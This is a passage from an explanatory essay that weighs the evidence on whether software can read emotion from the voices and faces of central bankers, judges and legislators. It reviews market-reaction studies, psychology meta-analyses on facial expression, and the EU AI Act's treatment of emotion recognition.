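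Two checks could settle the question. One is to compare different broadcasters' recordings of the same press conference, since a sound method would give the same answer the same label in each. The other is to score the journalists. If their labels also changed from happy to angry between March and June 2019, the cause is probably in the recording. Gorodnichenko and colleagues have placed their *Data and Code* (2023) in a public archive, so anyone could run either check in days.

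Bad recordings would not explain the share price result, though, because errors unrelated to the market weaken a real association instead of creating a false one. Such errors do make it less clear what the score measures, and the price result could still be due to chance or confounding.

### Press reports as a benchmark

Gorodnichenko and colleagues acknowledge that they have no standard benchmark for their scores. They instead compare the scores with press reports on four sessions, a check they describe as tentative. The match is clearest for Bernanke's September 2013 session, which had a tone score of −0.89. Journalists kept asking whether it had been a mistake to talk in June about reducing the Fed's bond purchases, and Bernanke was on the defensive.

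In the accepted manuscript, Gorodnichenko and colleagues check Yellen's unusually positive session of 17 September 2015 (0.83 in the article and 0.88 in the appendix) against evidence that is mostly from 2014. Two of the three articles they quote about the session, from the *Guardian* and *Business Insider*, have web addresses dated June 2014. The economic background they give, an unemployment rate of 6.3% and a spike in inflation, is also from 2014. Yellen gave the same unemployment rate on 18 June 2014 and said that recent inflation readings had been a bit high, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen's Press Conference* (2014). In September 2015, unemployment was 5.1% and inflation was below target, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen's FOMC Press Conference Opening Statement* (2015).

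Most of the description offered as evidence for one of Yellen's most positive scores therefore comes from June 2014, one of her most negative sessions. The network labelled two of her answers that day as positive and 14 as negative, for a tone of −0.75.

The mix-up matters more for the claim that the scores agree with what listeners heard than for the price estimates, which don't use the press reports. It also shows how easily a press report can be made to fit a score. The misdated articles described Yellen as unconvinced that the economy was improving, and Gorodnichenko and colleagues suggested that she sounded positive to signal a brighter outlook. Reports of the same session can also conflict. *Fortune* headlined its report on the June 2014 session *Yellen paints a gloomy picture for U.S. economy* (Matthews, 2014), while NPR described the session as upbeat in its headline (Ydstie, 2014).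 Both reports were mainly about what Yellen said. To validate a voice score, researchers would need listeners to rate the voice, ideally with the words masked.

### How much 36 sessions can show

The price estimate rests on 36 press conferences, because tone does not vary across the other 32 meetings. A rough calculation shows how imprecise that makes it. In those years the S&P 500 moved by about 0.9% on an ordinary day, so over six trading days its typical movement was 0.9 × √6 = 2.2%. With a standard deviation of 0.75 for tone, the standard error of b₁ is about

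2.2 / (0.75 × √36) = 0.49 percentage points

An estimate of 1% is about two standard errors from zero. That agrees with the published result, which is significant at the 10% level.

In a sample this small, an estimate has to be above 1.645 × 0.49 = 0.8% to pass the 10% threshold. If the true effect were 0.3%, an estimate could be significant only if it were almost three times too large. Gorodnichenko and colleagues also estimated the effect of tone on 19 prices, exchange rates and spreads at 16 horizons, which makes 304 coefficients. Many overlap, so there are far fewer than 304 separate tests, but some would pass by luck. The results for share prices and expected volatility support each other less than they seem to, since volatility indices usually fall when shares rise.

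Another problem is that the price change is measured from the market's opening, hours before the chair speaks in the afternoon, so it includes the reaction to the committee's decision. Gorodnichenko and colleagues therefore also looked at individual answers. A positive answer was associated with a rise of about one basis point while the chair was speaking. If all 19 answers in an average session were positive, and each added one basis point that did not fade, the total would be 19 basis points, or about a fifth of the five-day estimate.

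The rest of the effect on share prices must come after the press conference. Gorodnichenko and colleagues suggest that investors take time to digest the chair's tone of voice, and that later messages from the Fed and the press amplify it. They found that the Fed's tweets and the news coverage both became more dovish after press conferences with a positive tone. But a dovish message would also lead to dovish tweets, dovish coverage and rising share prices, even if the chair's voice had no effect. The equation controls for text sentiment to rule this out, but the model that measures sentiment classified only 81% of test sentences correctly. Text sentiment is also correlated with tone (0.48 for the opening remarks), so some of the effect of the words could be attributed to the voice. Gorodnichenko and colleagues say they cannot rule this out completely, though their results held under several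 other measures of the text.

### Testimony before Congress

In *More Than Words*, Alexopoulos, Han and colleagues (2022) separated the voice from the words more neatly. Twice a year the Fed chair testifies to both houses of Congress, usually within a day or two of each other, and reads nearly the same prepared remarks to each. If share prices move differently during the same passage at the second hearing, the difference can't be due to the words.

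They studied 32 testimonies by Bernanke and Yellen between 2010 and 2017. The voice score is the speaker's average pitch relative to their own norm. For the face, they used FaceReader, the program that Tasli and Ivan ran on the Turkish candidates, and averaged its scores for sadness, anger, fear and disgust. They left out the muscles around the mouth because talking moves them. They also scored the text for positive and negative wording, and matched all the scores to share prices to the second.

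During the prepared remarks, a one-standard-deviation increase in positive wording went with a rise of about 1 basis point in the S&P 500 within minutes. The rise was about 5 basis points for a less negative face and about 2 for higher pitch, though the result for pitch was significant only in the question sessions. When the same remarks were delivered on two days, the market's responses to voice and face were in the same direction and about twice as large. This is the best evidence in this literature that delivery matters separately from wording, but it comes from only 14 pairs of testimonies, and investors' mood may change overnight.

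Alexopoulos and colleagues left FaceReader's "happy" score out of the face measure partly because it gave "counterintuitive and less significant results". They argue, plausibly, that a smile is easy to control and so less informative, but choosing a measure by its results makes a significant finding more likely even if there is no real effect. In the question sessions, the market responses to Yellen's wording and face were insignificant or had the wrong sign, and the response to her voice was half as large as the response to Bernanke's.

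Alexopoulos and colleagues also scored the members of Congress who asked the questions. Prices responded to the members' emotions in much the same way, only more weakly, even though investors have little reason to care about those emotions. The subject under discussion may therefore be affecting both the speakers' voices and the market.

The minute-by-minute results don't add up to the daily ones. A typical testimony has about 28 blocks of speech. If the chair scored one standard deviation higher in all of them and every price rise lasted, wording would add about 28 basis points, voice 56 and face 140. The daily estimates of the effect one to two weeks later were 90 for wording, 60 for voice and about zero for face. Only the voice results are consistent, and the face effect, the strongest within minutes, had vanished by the end of the day. Alexopoulos and colleagues interpret this as a short-lived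 response to the face, but with 32 testimonies, most of the daily estimates are too imprecise to show whether they are right.

### Do the studies agree?

Filippo Curti and Sophia Kazinnik's *Let's Face It* (2023) examined the faces of Fed chairs at press conferences. According to Alexopoulos and colleagues, Curti and Kazinnik found that negative expressions lowered share prices and raised expected volatility, in line with the results from Congress, though the effect was somewhat smaller.

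Kanelis and Siklos (2024), in *Emotion in Euro Area Monetary Policy Communication and Bond Yields*, scored 2,336 answers by Mario Draghi, former president of the European Central Bank (ECB). They trained seven networks on the same two acted corpora as Gorodnichenko and colleagues, and the networks correctly labelled about 91% of the clips held back from training. They criticised the earlier study for averaging the sound over each answer, and used a type of network that tracks how the sound changes over time. They dropped one press conference because their networks disagreed about it and ten others because the audio was poor, so recording quality did vary between sessions, at least at the ECB.

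Kanelis and Siklos measured how government bond yields changed in the minutes after each press conference. When Draghi's voice and words were both positive, yields rose on short-term German bonds and on French bonds. When both were negative, yields rose in Italy. Spanish yields did not respond. The rise in Italy contradicted their prediction that negative emotion would lower yields. They explain it as investors demanding extra interest for Italy's risk. That makes economic sense, but they arrived at the explanation after seeing the result, and a theory that can explain a rise, a fall or no change is hard to refute.

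The table sets the four studies side by side. Figures are for a one-standard-deviation change.

| Study | Speeches | Emotion score | Share prices after a more positive score | Interest rates after a more positive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorodnichenko and colleagues | 36 Fed press conferences | Emotion labels for the voice | About 75 basis points higher after five days | No significant change in government bonds |
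| Curti and Kazinnik | Fed press conferences | Negative facial expressions | Higher | No significant change in expected rates |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 32 testimonies to Congress | Pitch; negative expressions of the upper face | About 2 (pitch) and 5 (face) basis points higher within minutes | Expected rates slightly higher |
| Kanelis and Siklos | ECB press conferences, 2013 to 2019 | Emotion labels for the voice, combined with words | Not studied | Higher in Germany and France, lower in Italy, unchanged in Spain |

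The three American studies agree on the direction of the effect on share prices but not on interest rates. The effect sizes are hard to compare because the time windows differ, but the two voice studies report similar effects in the days after the event, about 75 and 60 basis points.

That similarity is less of a replication than it appears, because the two voice scores measure different things. Alexopoulos and colleagues treat higher pitch as positive, while Gorodnichenko and colleagues use a network that sorts answers into happy and angry. In Geng and colleagues' recordings, both emotions raised pitch by nearly the same amount, so a chair whose pitch rose could score as more positive in one study and more negative in the other. Nobody has run both methods on the same speeches. If the two scores turned out to be unrelated, at least one of the matching results would need a different explanation.

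In a newer study, described in the newsletter Bullish Securities Triumvirate's *The Emotions of Monetary Policy*, Barry and colleagues (2025) scored faces, voices and texts from 100 ECB press conferences between May 2012 and July 2023. Their voice model is a version of Wav2Vec 2.0 trained on podcasts instead of actors. The period includes all the Draghi sessions that Kanelis and Siklos scored, so comparing the two sets of voice scores would be easy and could help show how much the training data matter.

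### Vocal pitch in Congress, court and parliament

Alexopoulos and colleagues took their pitch measure from *Pitch Perfect* (2019), a political science study in which Bryce Dietrich, Matthew Hayes and Diana O'Brien measured pitch in more than 70,000 speeches on the floor of the US House of Representatives. They compared the pitch of each speech with the speaker's usual pitch, which removes the difference between men's and women's voices, and took a rise as a sign of emotional arousal. Women members' pitch rose more when they talked about women than when they talked about other subjects, and more than their male colleagues' pitch did. A further analysis suggested that intense speeches may influence how other members vote.

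Pitch has advantages over emotion labels. Researchers can check it by hand, and measuring it requires neither acted training clips nor a judgment about whether the emotion is pleasant. A change of microphone also affects pitch less, because pitch is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate and doesn't depend on how loud the recording is. Poor sound can still cause tracking errors.

*Emotional Arousal Predicts Voting on the U.S. Supreme Court* (2019), by Dietrich, Ryan Enos and Maya Sen, used more than 3,000 hours of oral arguments from 30 years. The researchers compared each justice's pitch when questioning the lawyers for the two sides, and found that justices tended to vote against the side they had addressed at a higher pitch. Pitch still helped to predict votes after the researchers controlled for legal and political factors and for the wording of the questions.

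Judging the gain requires knowing how accurate forecasts can be without the audio. The Court overturns the lower court's decision in roughly two cases out of three, so always predicting reversal gets about two thirds of outcomes right. Taking each justice's political leanings into account can improve on that. With thousands of votes, even a slight association is statistically significant, so adding pitch to such a forecast can produce a significant improvement while changing few individual predictions.

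Pitch also rises for reasons that have little to do with feeling:

- Speakers raise it to be heard over noise or interruptions, and a justice who disagrees with a lawyer probably interrupts more.
- Many questions end on a rising pitch, so a justice who asks one side more questions will have a higher average towards that side.
- People use pitch to stress a word, so a carefully argued objection may have a higher average than a friendly request for clarification.

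Each of these could predict a justice's vote even if the justice felt calm. Controlling for the transcript solves part of the problem, but transcripts rarely record volume or emphasis.

Rask and Hjorth (2025), in *Partisan Conflict in Nonverbal Communication*, applied a similar measure to more than two decades of debates in the Danish parliament. They interpret changes in a speaker's pitch as signals of conflict between parties. Arousal followed polarisation between the parties and predicted members' later behaviour in the legislature, even when Rask and Hjorth accounted for the words spoken. Arousal also followed members' electoral and policy incentives, which they take as a sign that members use it strategically.

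*Pitch Perfect* uses vocal pitch because speakers find small changes in it hard to control. An involuntary rise in pitch is evidence about a speaker's inner state, but if legislators raise their pitch because voters or party colleagues expect a fight, it is evidence about tactics. Both accounts predict that pitch will rise in a bitter debate and that the speaker will then vote against the other side, so more accurate predictions of votes can't show which account is right.

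### What a successful prediction proves

A score can predict how listeners react even if it is wrong about what the speaker feels, because it only has to pick up something they can hear. Suppose a Fed chair is cheerful but has a cold, and the software labels the low, rough, slow voice sad. Traders hear weariness, wonder what the chair knows, and sell. The score has predicted the fall in share prices, and a panel of listeners might even have agreed with it, but the chair was not sad.

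The software may measure something other than what traders respond to. The policy message or hostile questioning can affect the score and the price separately, so the two can be correlated even if the speaker's voice doesn't move the price. Price changes can also affect the voice. If shares drop after the committee's decision, journalists may ask harder questions and the chair may sound tense. Timing each answer to the second removes much of this reverse causation, and comparing identical remarks on two days removes much of the confounding, which is why the testimony study is more convincing on delivery than the larger daily estimates.

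Predictions can also become self-fulfilling. Gorodnichenko and colleagues expect an arms race in the analysis of chairs' voices and faces. If enough funds buy whenever the same program scores a voice as happy, their buying will move prices even if the score is wrong. The scores could then predict prices better after publication without measuring emotion any more accurately.

If the scores failed to predict votes or prices, that would prove just as little about whether they measure emotion. Spanish bond yields did not react to Draghi, but the networks may still have been right about how positive or negative he sounded. Investors may have been paying attention to something else.

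Users who care only about prices still need to know whether the association will last, and new data would test that better than further checks on the old data. The Fed has held a press conference after every scheduled meeting since 2019, adding about 50 sessions by the end of 2025. A researcher could score these with the original network, unchanged, and test the single prediction that share prices are 1% higher after five days for each one-unit increase in tone. If tone and prices varied as much as before, the standard error would be about 2.2 / (0.75 × √50) = 0.41 percentage points. A true effect of 1% would then probably be detectable, while an effect that arose by chance in the first 36 sessions would probably shrink towards zero.

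## Laboratory evidence on whether a face or voice shows what a person feels

Even if a program identified every expression correctly, someone would still have to infer the feeling from the expression. A reporter who relies on an anger score to write that a minister "was furious" has made that inference. Psychologists have tested it by provoking emotions in volunteers and recording their faces and voices.

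### Provoking an emotion and watching the face

In a typical experiment, volunteers look at a photograph or a film clip, or hear a story in which someone insults them. They rate what they feel, and trained coders mark the action units in a recording of their faces. Researchers expect anger to produce a scowl, which combines a lowered brow, raised upper eyelids, tightened lids and tightened lips. They expect happiness to produce raised cheeks and pulled-up lip corners.

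Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed this research for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The five scientists, from rival theoretical camps, spent two years reviewing more than 1,000 studies, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media*. They examined how often each expected facial expression appears when people feel the emotion (reliability, which here doesn't mean agreement between raters) and how rarely it appears when they don't (specificity). A smoke alarm that goes off in every fire, but also whenever someone makes toast, is reliable in this sense but not specific.

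Testing whether a face or voice shows what a person feels requires a measure of the feeling, and nobody has a good one. Sweating, heart rate and brain activity do not identify emotions consistently. In anger, for example, skin conductance, a measure of sweating, can rise, fall or stay the same. Most experiments therefore rely on what volunteers report, although some people cannot put their feelings into words and others are unaware of them. Barrett and colleagues conclude that every such study measures agreement between human judgements, not accuracy against a known feeling. Errors in the self-reports also make the link between face and feeling look weaker than it is.

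### How often the expected face appears

Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, two Spanish psychologists, have pooled these experiments more than once. Barrett and colleagues relied on their 2018 version, which covered 76 studies and 4,487 people. A later version is Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*

| Measure | Average | Range across emotions |
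|---|---|---|
| Share of emotional episodes with the expected face (2018) | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.35 |
| Correlation between strength of emotion and strength of expression (2018) | 0.31 | 0.06 to 0.45 |
| Co-occurrence, complete expressions only (2021) | 0.13 | not given here |
| Co-occurrence, complete or partial expressions (2021) | 0.23 | not given here |
| Correlation between strength of emotion and strength of expression (2021) | 0.30 | not given here |

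People who were feeling one of the six emotions did not make the expected face in about four episodes out of five. Still, an earlier version from 2017 found the expected face more often than chance for every emotion except fear. Some of its averages for single emotions came from only one to three results, so differences between emotions are uncertain.

Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann's 2013 review, *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression*, found a close link between amusement and smiling, and much looser links between surprise or disgust and their expected expressions. Evidence on anger was scarce and pointed to a weak link. The review concluded that neither deliberate suppression nor weak emotion, such as the mild feelings a film clip might provoke in a laboratory, could account for the missing expressions.

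Studies of strong emotions outside the laboratory give similar results. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other showed a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the lip corners and which many psychologists have taken as a sign of real happiness. In the first study, all eight were interacting with someone when they smiled this way. Whether the fighter was engaging with an audience, which a politician on a podium always has, predicted the smile better than how happy the fighter reported being.

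Posed faces match the predicted expressions better than spontaneous faces do, sometimes by a wide margin. Barrett and colleagues found this by comparing the pooled spontaneous results with two studies in which students posed emotions, one in Canada and Gabon and the other in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States. One possible reason is that posing draws on people's shared beliefs about what an angry or frightened person looks like. Training software on posed faces builds those beliefs into it.

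Trained performers vary more than students. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) studied photographs of well-known actors playing out written scenarios. Three experts coded the action units in 604 of them, according to Northeastern Global News' *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI*. As the paper's title indicates, the actors did not scowl for anger and only for anger, as they should have if each emotion had its own expression. An actor with a whole scene to work with may choose a laugh over a scowl to show anger, and a practised politician may do the same.

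### One face, several causes

A facial expression that appeared only with its expected emotion would be useful evidence of that emotion, even if the expression were rare. Most studies have not reported how often each expression appears without the emotion, so nobody can properly calculate how reliably it indicates that emotion. The existing examples are discouraging. People can produce a Duchenne smile on purpose when they are not happy, and often do so to show friendliness or submission. They also scowl when they are confused or concentrating.

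*Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) includes a photograph of a woman with furrowed brows, tightly shut eyes and a wide-open mouth. Viewers who see only her face may think she is terrified. The full picture shows Serena Williams just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Face software also crops the picture to the face before scoring it, which removes the context a viewer would use to judge the emotion correctly.

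When viewers can describe a scowling face in their own words, as the Himba listeners did with sounds, some see sadness. Others see concentration, hunger or a wish to be left alone, and a classifier with seven classes has no label for any of these.

### The voice

Researchers have tested the voice less thoroughly. Most studies of vocal emotion use actors, so they compare sounds with the emotion the actor meant to convey. The best evidence about inner states comes from studies of stress. *Vocal Indices of Stress* (Giddens and colleagues, 2013) reviewed more than 50 studies, with stressors that ranged from telling lies to space flight. Well-controlled studies reported higher pitch more often than any other effect, but not all of them found it. Pitch therefore carries some information about stress, but it doesn't reveal whether the speaker is frightened, angry or excited.

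Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger (2018), in *The Mirror to Our Soul?*, tested how well listeners could identify particular emotions in 1,877 posed and spontaneous voice clips from 23 collections. Listeners identified intense emotions in spontaneous speech about as well as earlier studies had found for posed speech. Weaker emotions were harder to identify. This is more encouraging than the results for faces, but the study did not test whether the voice matched the speaker's own report. Where El-Tawil and colleagues had both speakers' reports and observers' ratings, the two were unrelated for arousal and only loosely related for valence.

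Kelly Damphousse and colleagues asked recently arrested people in an Oklahoma jail whether they had used drugs, ran their answers through two commercial programs that look for stress in the voice, and then checked the answers with urine tests. The programs flagged about 15% of the people who lied and 8.5% of those who told the truth. Lying is not an emotion, and the programs date from the 2000s, but the study shows how badly a product already sold to police forces can do when its results are checked against the truth.

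### What machine learning has settled

In 2026 Barrett and colleagues returned to the subject in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Some scientists had hoped that machine learning would end a century of argument about whether emotions come in fixed categories, each with its own expression. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) introduces the article with software that assigned emotions even to a painting, rating the Mona Lisa in 2005 as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry.

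InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026) examines machine learning studies from both sides of the dispute. One side holds that emotions are built into the brain and have universal expressions. The other side, constructionism, holds that the brain uses context and past experience to construct each emotion and its display for the occasion. Readers should bear in mind that Barrett is one of the founders of constructionism. The article concludes that the models only reproduced the assumptions and examples their developers had supplied.

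A network learns to reproduce its reference labels, and in the study of 6 million videos one group of raters supplied those labels. *Labels and Emotions Machine Learning's Scientific Objects* adds that researchers adopted such labels partly because the psychology of expression already consisted of facial images with emotion labels, the format machine learning needs.

InternetUA also reports the article's best-known figure, that people in Western studies scowl in only about 35% of episodes of anger. This matches the top of the range in the 2018 meta-analysis. In the other 65%, they respond in other ways, from quiet solidarity to banging a fist on the table. Observers would notice a banged fist, so the figure measures how often angry people scowl, not how often their anger is visible.

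The article proposes testing the same varied data under different theories, and including voice, words and context. In one version, researchers would train one model to predict people's reported feelings from the face alone, and another to predict them from the face, the situation and the person's habits. If expressions are universal, the second model should do little better on new people. Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri's layered model of the voice, in which the individual speaker contributed most, is an early step toward this, although it predicted intended emotions rather than reported feelings.

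### The case for regular expressions

Witkower, Rule and Tracy drew the opposite conclusion from Durán and Fernández-Dols's 2021 meta-analysis. In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), they point out that its pooled effects are up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported by earlier meta-analyses in the field. They also object that the main analyses excluded studies that compared the same person at different moments, and that studies of "amusement" did not count towards happiness, although the link between amusement and smiling is the strongest found so far.

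Some people's faces move much more than others', which weakens a correlation calculated across people. Following one person over time removes that difference, much as Ng and others who use political footage do by subtracting each speaker's baseline. The correlation between feeling and expression within a single speaker may therefore be higher than 0.30.

Most of the disagreement is about what counts as a large effect. By the conversion used earlier for the parliamentary clips, a correlation of 0.30 means that if two people differ in how strongly they feel an emotion, the one with the stronger feeling will show the stronger expression about 60% of the time. Measurement error makes the correlation look weaker than it is. Assuming reliabilities of 0.7 for the self-reports and 0.8 for the facial coding, the corrected correlation is 0.30 / √(0.7 × 0.8) = 0.40, and the 60% becomes 63%. That is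 enough to show that emotions influence faces, but too low for judging one speaker with much confidence. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* similarly argues that the evidence refutes both the view that faces and situations are unrelated and the view that they match perfectly.

A second reply is that the experiments looked for too few signals. Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who defend the idea of basic emotions, accept in Emotion Researcher's *Debate* that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. They argue that the signal is spread over the face, gaze, voice, head, body and touch, and unfolds over time. On this view, amusement combines a laughing face with a backward tip of the head. Keltner and others now describe more than 20 such patterns. Nikolic (2026) adds blushing and tears, which are hard to produce on purpose. The usual seven-class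 output of recognition systems records neither.

If this is right, a program that follows the whole body and the voice over several seconds could do better than one that scores single frames of a face. It would not make existing scores more reliable, because most of them come from the face or the voice alone. No one has shown how often the fuller patterns appear when a person has the feeling and when they don't. For emotions beyond the usual six, Barrett and colleagues found too few studies of spontaneous behaviour to judge either frequency.

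### From a scowl to a probability

Suppose a speaker is angry in 10% of the moments in a debate. The speaker scowls in 35% of the angry moments and, out of concentration or for effect, in 20% of the others. The software detects 60% of scowls and wrongly reports a scowl in 20% of the moments without one. In this example, only the 35% comes from research, and the other numbers are assumptions for illustration. The assumed error rates for the software are plausible, since Major and Tomašević's classifier, tested on leaders' videos, caught about 62% of the faces that coders saw as negative and wrongly flagged about 26% of the rest.

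Out of 1,000 moments:

| | Angry | Not angry | Total | Share angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All moments | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Speaker scowls | 35 | 180 | 215 | 16% |
| Software reports a scowl | 34 | 252 | 286 | 12% |

The software flags 34 angry moments as scowls: 21 of the 35 with a scowl and 13 of the 65 without one. It also flags 252 moments without anger, 108 with a scowl and 144 without. A "scowl" flag therefore raises the probability of anger from 10% to 34 / 286, or about 12%. Software that identified scowls perfectly would raise it only to 16%.

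The result depends on the assumptions, so the next table changes one at a time.

| Assumption changed | After a flag from flawless software | After a flag from the assumed software |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 12% |
| Angry speakers scowl 70% of the time | 28% | 16% |
| Speakers who are not angry scowl only 5% of the time | 44% | 15% |
| The speaker is angry half the time | 64% | 55% |

Better software helps most when people rarely scowl unless they are angry, but most studies have not reported how often people scowl without anger. In the last row, the flag adds little to what the researcher already assumed. Someone who knows the speaker has just lost a vote may learn more from that than from the program.

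Many flags should be better evidence of anger than one. If the software flagged ten out of ten moments, the speaker was either angry throughout or never angry, and the errors were independent, the probability of anger would rise from 10% to about 44%. But the software's errors cluster, as they did in Major and Tomašević's videos, so the gain would be much smaller.

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons over time. If the share of flagged moments rises from 28.6% to 30%, the speaker may be angrier, but may equally be concentrating more or filmed by a lower camera. At these rates, a speaker who is never angry would be flagged in 28% of moments and one who is always angry in 34%, so even a one-percentage-point error in the false alarm rate would outweigh a large real change in mood.

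### Speakers who display for a living

Most of the volunteers in these experiments had no reason to hide or exaggerate their feelings, but politicians do. A candidate may suppress a scowl to look presidential, or scowl at a policy that does not anger him because his supporters expect it. If speakers who are not angry scowl as often as those who are, a scowl is no evidence of anger, and the probability that a scowling speaker is angry stays at 10%, however well the software detects scowls.

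Some psychologists think this describes ordinary life too. Alan Fridlund sees a facial display as a message to someone, not a leak of inner feeling. *Faces, Words, and Emotions* uses this idea to explain why people scowl only some of the time when they are angry. Signalling a threat has little point when nobody is there to receive it, and anger about structural inequality calls for a different bodily response from confronting a person who has just insulted you. A parliamentary speech is unusual because it combines an abstract grievance with an opponent a few metres away, whose presence could make a scowl more likely without making the speaker any angrier.

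In a rare attempt to test whether public speakers control their faces, Ng analysed 46 Federal Reserve press conferences held between 2011 and 2020. Ng reasoned that negative expressions unsettle markets and the Fed wants calm markets, so a chair who controlled expressions strategically would show fewer negative ones with experience. Ng added up the scores for anger, fear and disgust from DeepFace, a free program, and compared them with each chair's baseline. As a chair held more conferences, negative expressions became more frequent and neutral ones less frequent, while happy and sad ones showed no significant trend. Ng concludes that the chairs do not control their expressions strategically, but concedes that conscious effort "cannot be explicitly tested".

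The conclusion goes further than the data support. A chair who is raising interest rates may want to look stern, and more negative expressions would then be a sign of control. A chair might also try to stay neutral and fail. Ng reports that the result holds in varying economic conditions, but with only three chairs, a trend over a chair's tenure is hard to separate from the effects of events during it, such as the pandemic in Jerome Powell's third year.

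In another test, Ng used deepfake software to put each chair's face on footage of another, while keeping the movements of the brow and mouth. DeepFace then gave different scores to what should have been the same expression. The largest change was in the disgust score when Powell's face replaced Janet Yellen's, while the scores for sadness, surprise and neutral were the most stable. Ng takes this as support for the idea that investors read the same expression differently on different people, but no investors took part in the test. The result is better evidence that an emotion score depends partly on whose face is scored, although the clips lasted only about 20 seconds and the swap may have altered the expressions.

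Nobody has a record of what a public speaker felt. A laboratory volunteer reports their feelings on a form a minute later and has little reason to lie. A prime minister asked the same question would answer with press coverage in mind, and a memoir written years later is no more reliable. The Federal Reserve's policy meetings allow a partial check, because full transcripts are published after about five years. Researchers could compare how worried a chair sounded in a meeting with how the software scored the press conference that followed. However, what a chair shows colleagues is also a display and may differ from what the chair felt.

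### How makers and lawmakers responded

Some systems only need to detect an expression. According to Northeastern Global News, a Canon subsidiary fitted its Beijing office in 2020 with doors that opened for a smile. Such doors work even if the employee is unhappy. Products that claim to detect feelings must also infer the feeling from the expression. Barrett and colleagues cite the example of Microsoft's Emotion API, a service for developers, whose website described emotions as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions".

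In June 2022 Microsoft withdrew its emotion recognition feature. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, cited the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are, doubts about whether inferences carry over between regions and groups, and privacy concerns. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers lost it by the end of June 2023. The company also retired its estimates of gender, age and some other attributes. As a result, nobody can now repeat the part of Ahmad and colleagues' comparison that used Microsoft's service on politicians.

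Amazon warned in the documentation for its Rekognition service that the output "is not a determination of the person's internal emotional state", according to Mind Matters' *The Machine Knows You Are Angry* (2019), which quotes a report in *Wired*. Elsewhere on its website, Amazon suggested that shops could use the service on live images of customers to track emotional trends.

In recital 44 of the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lawmakers expressed serious concerns about the scientific basis of systems that infer emotions. They listed as key shortcomings "the limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability", the same three that Barrett and colleagues named in 2019.

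The ban that follows covers much less than the doubts do. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has prohibited the sale and use of AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Parliament also wanted the ban to cover policing and border control, but the final text leaves them out. A newspaper, university or investment fund that scores a televised speech therefore does not normally break the ban.

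A parliament is arguably a "workplace", since its members work there, and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the word broadly. But recital 44 justifies the ban by the imbalance of power at work and in education, and a journalist has no such power over a minister. A party leadership that scored its own members' voices to decide who speaks in debates would be much closer to being covered by the ban.

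Outside the ban, the Act classes emotion recognition systems as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. A separate duty, due to apply from August 2026, requires whoever uses such a system to inform the people exposed to it. It is unclear how this would work for a politician in archive footage. Systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research are exempt, but a newsroom that buys a commercial product can't rely on that exemption.

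The Act's definition covers systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes faces and voices but not transcripts. Under recital 18, detecting a readily apparent expression, such as a frown or a raised voice, does not count unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A program would therefore fall under the definition if it reported "angry in 30% of frames", but not if it reported "brow lowered in 30% of frames" from the same video.
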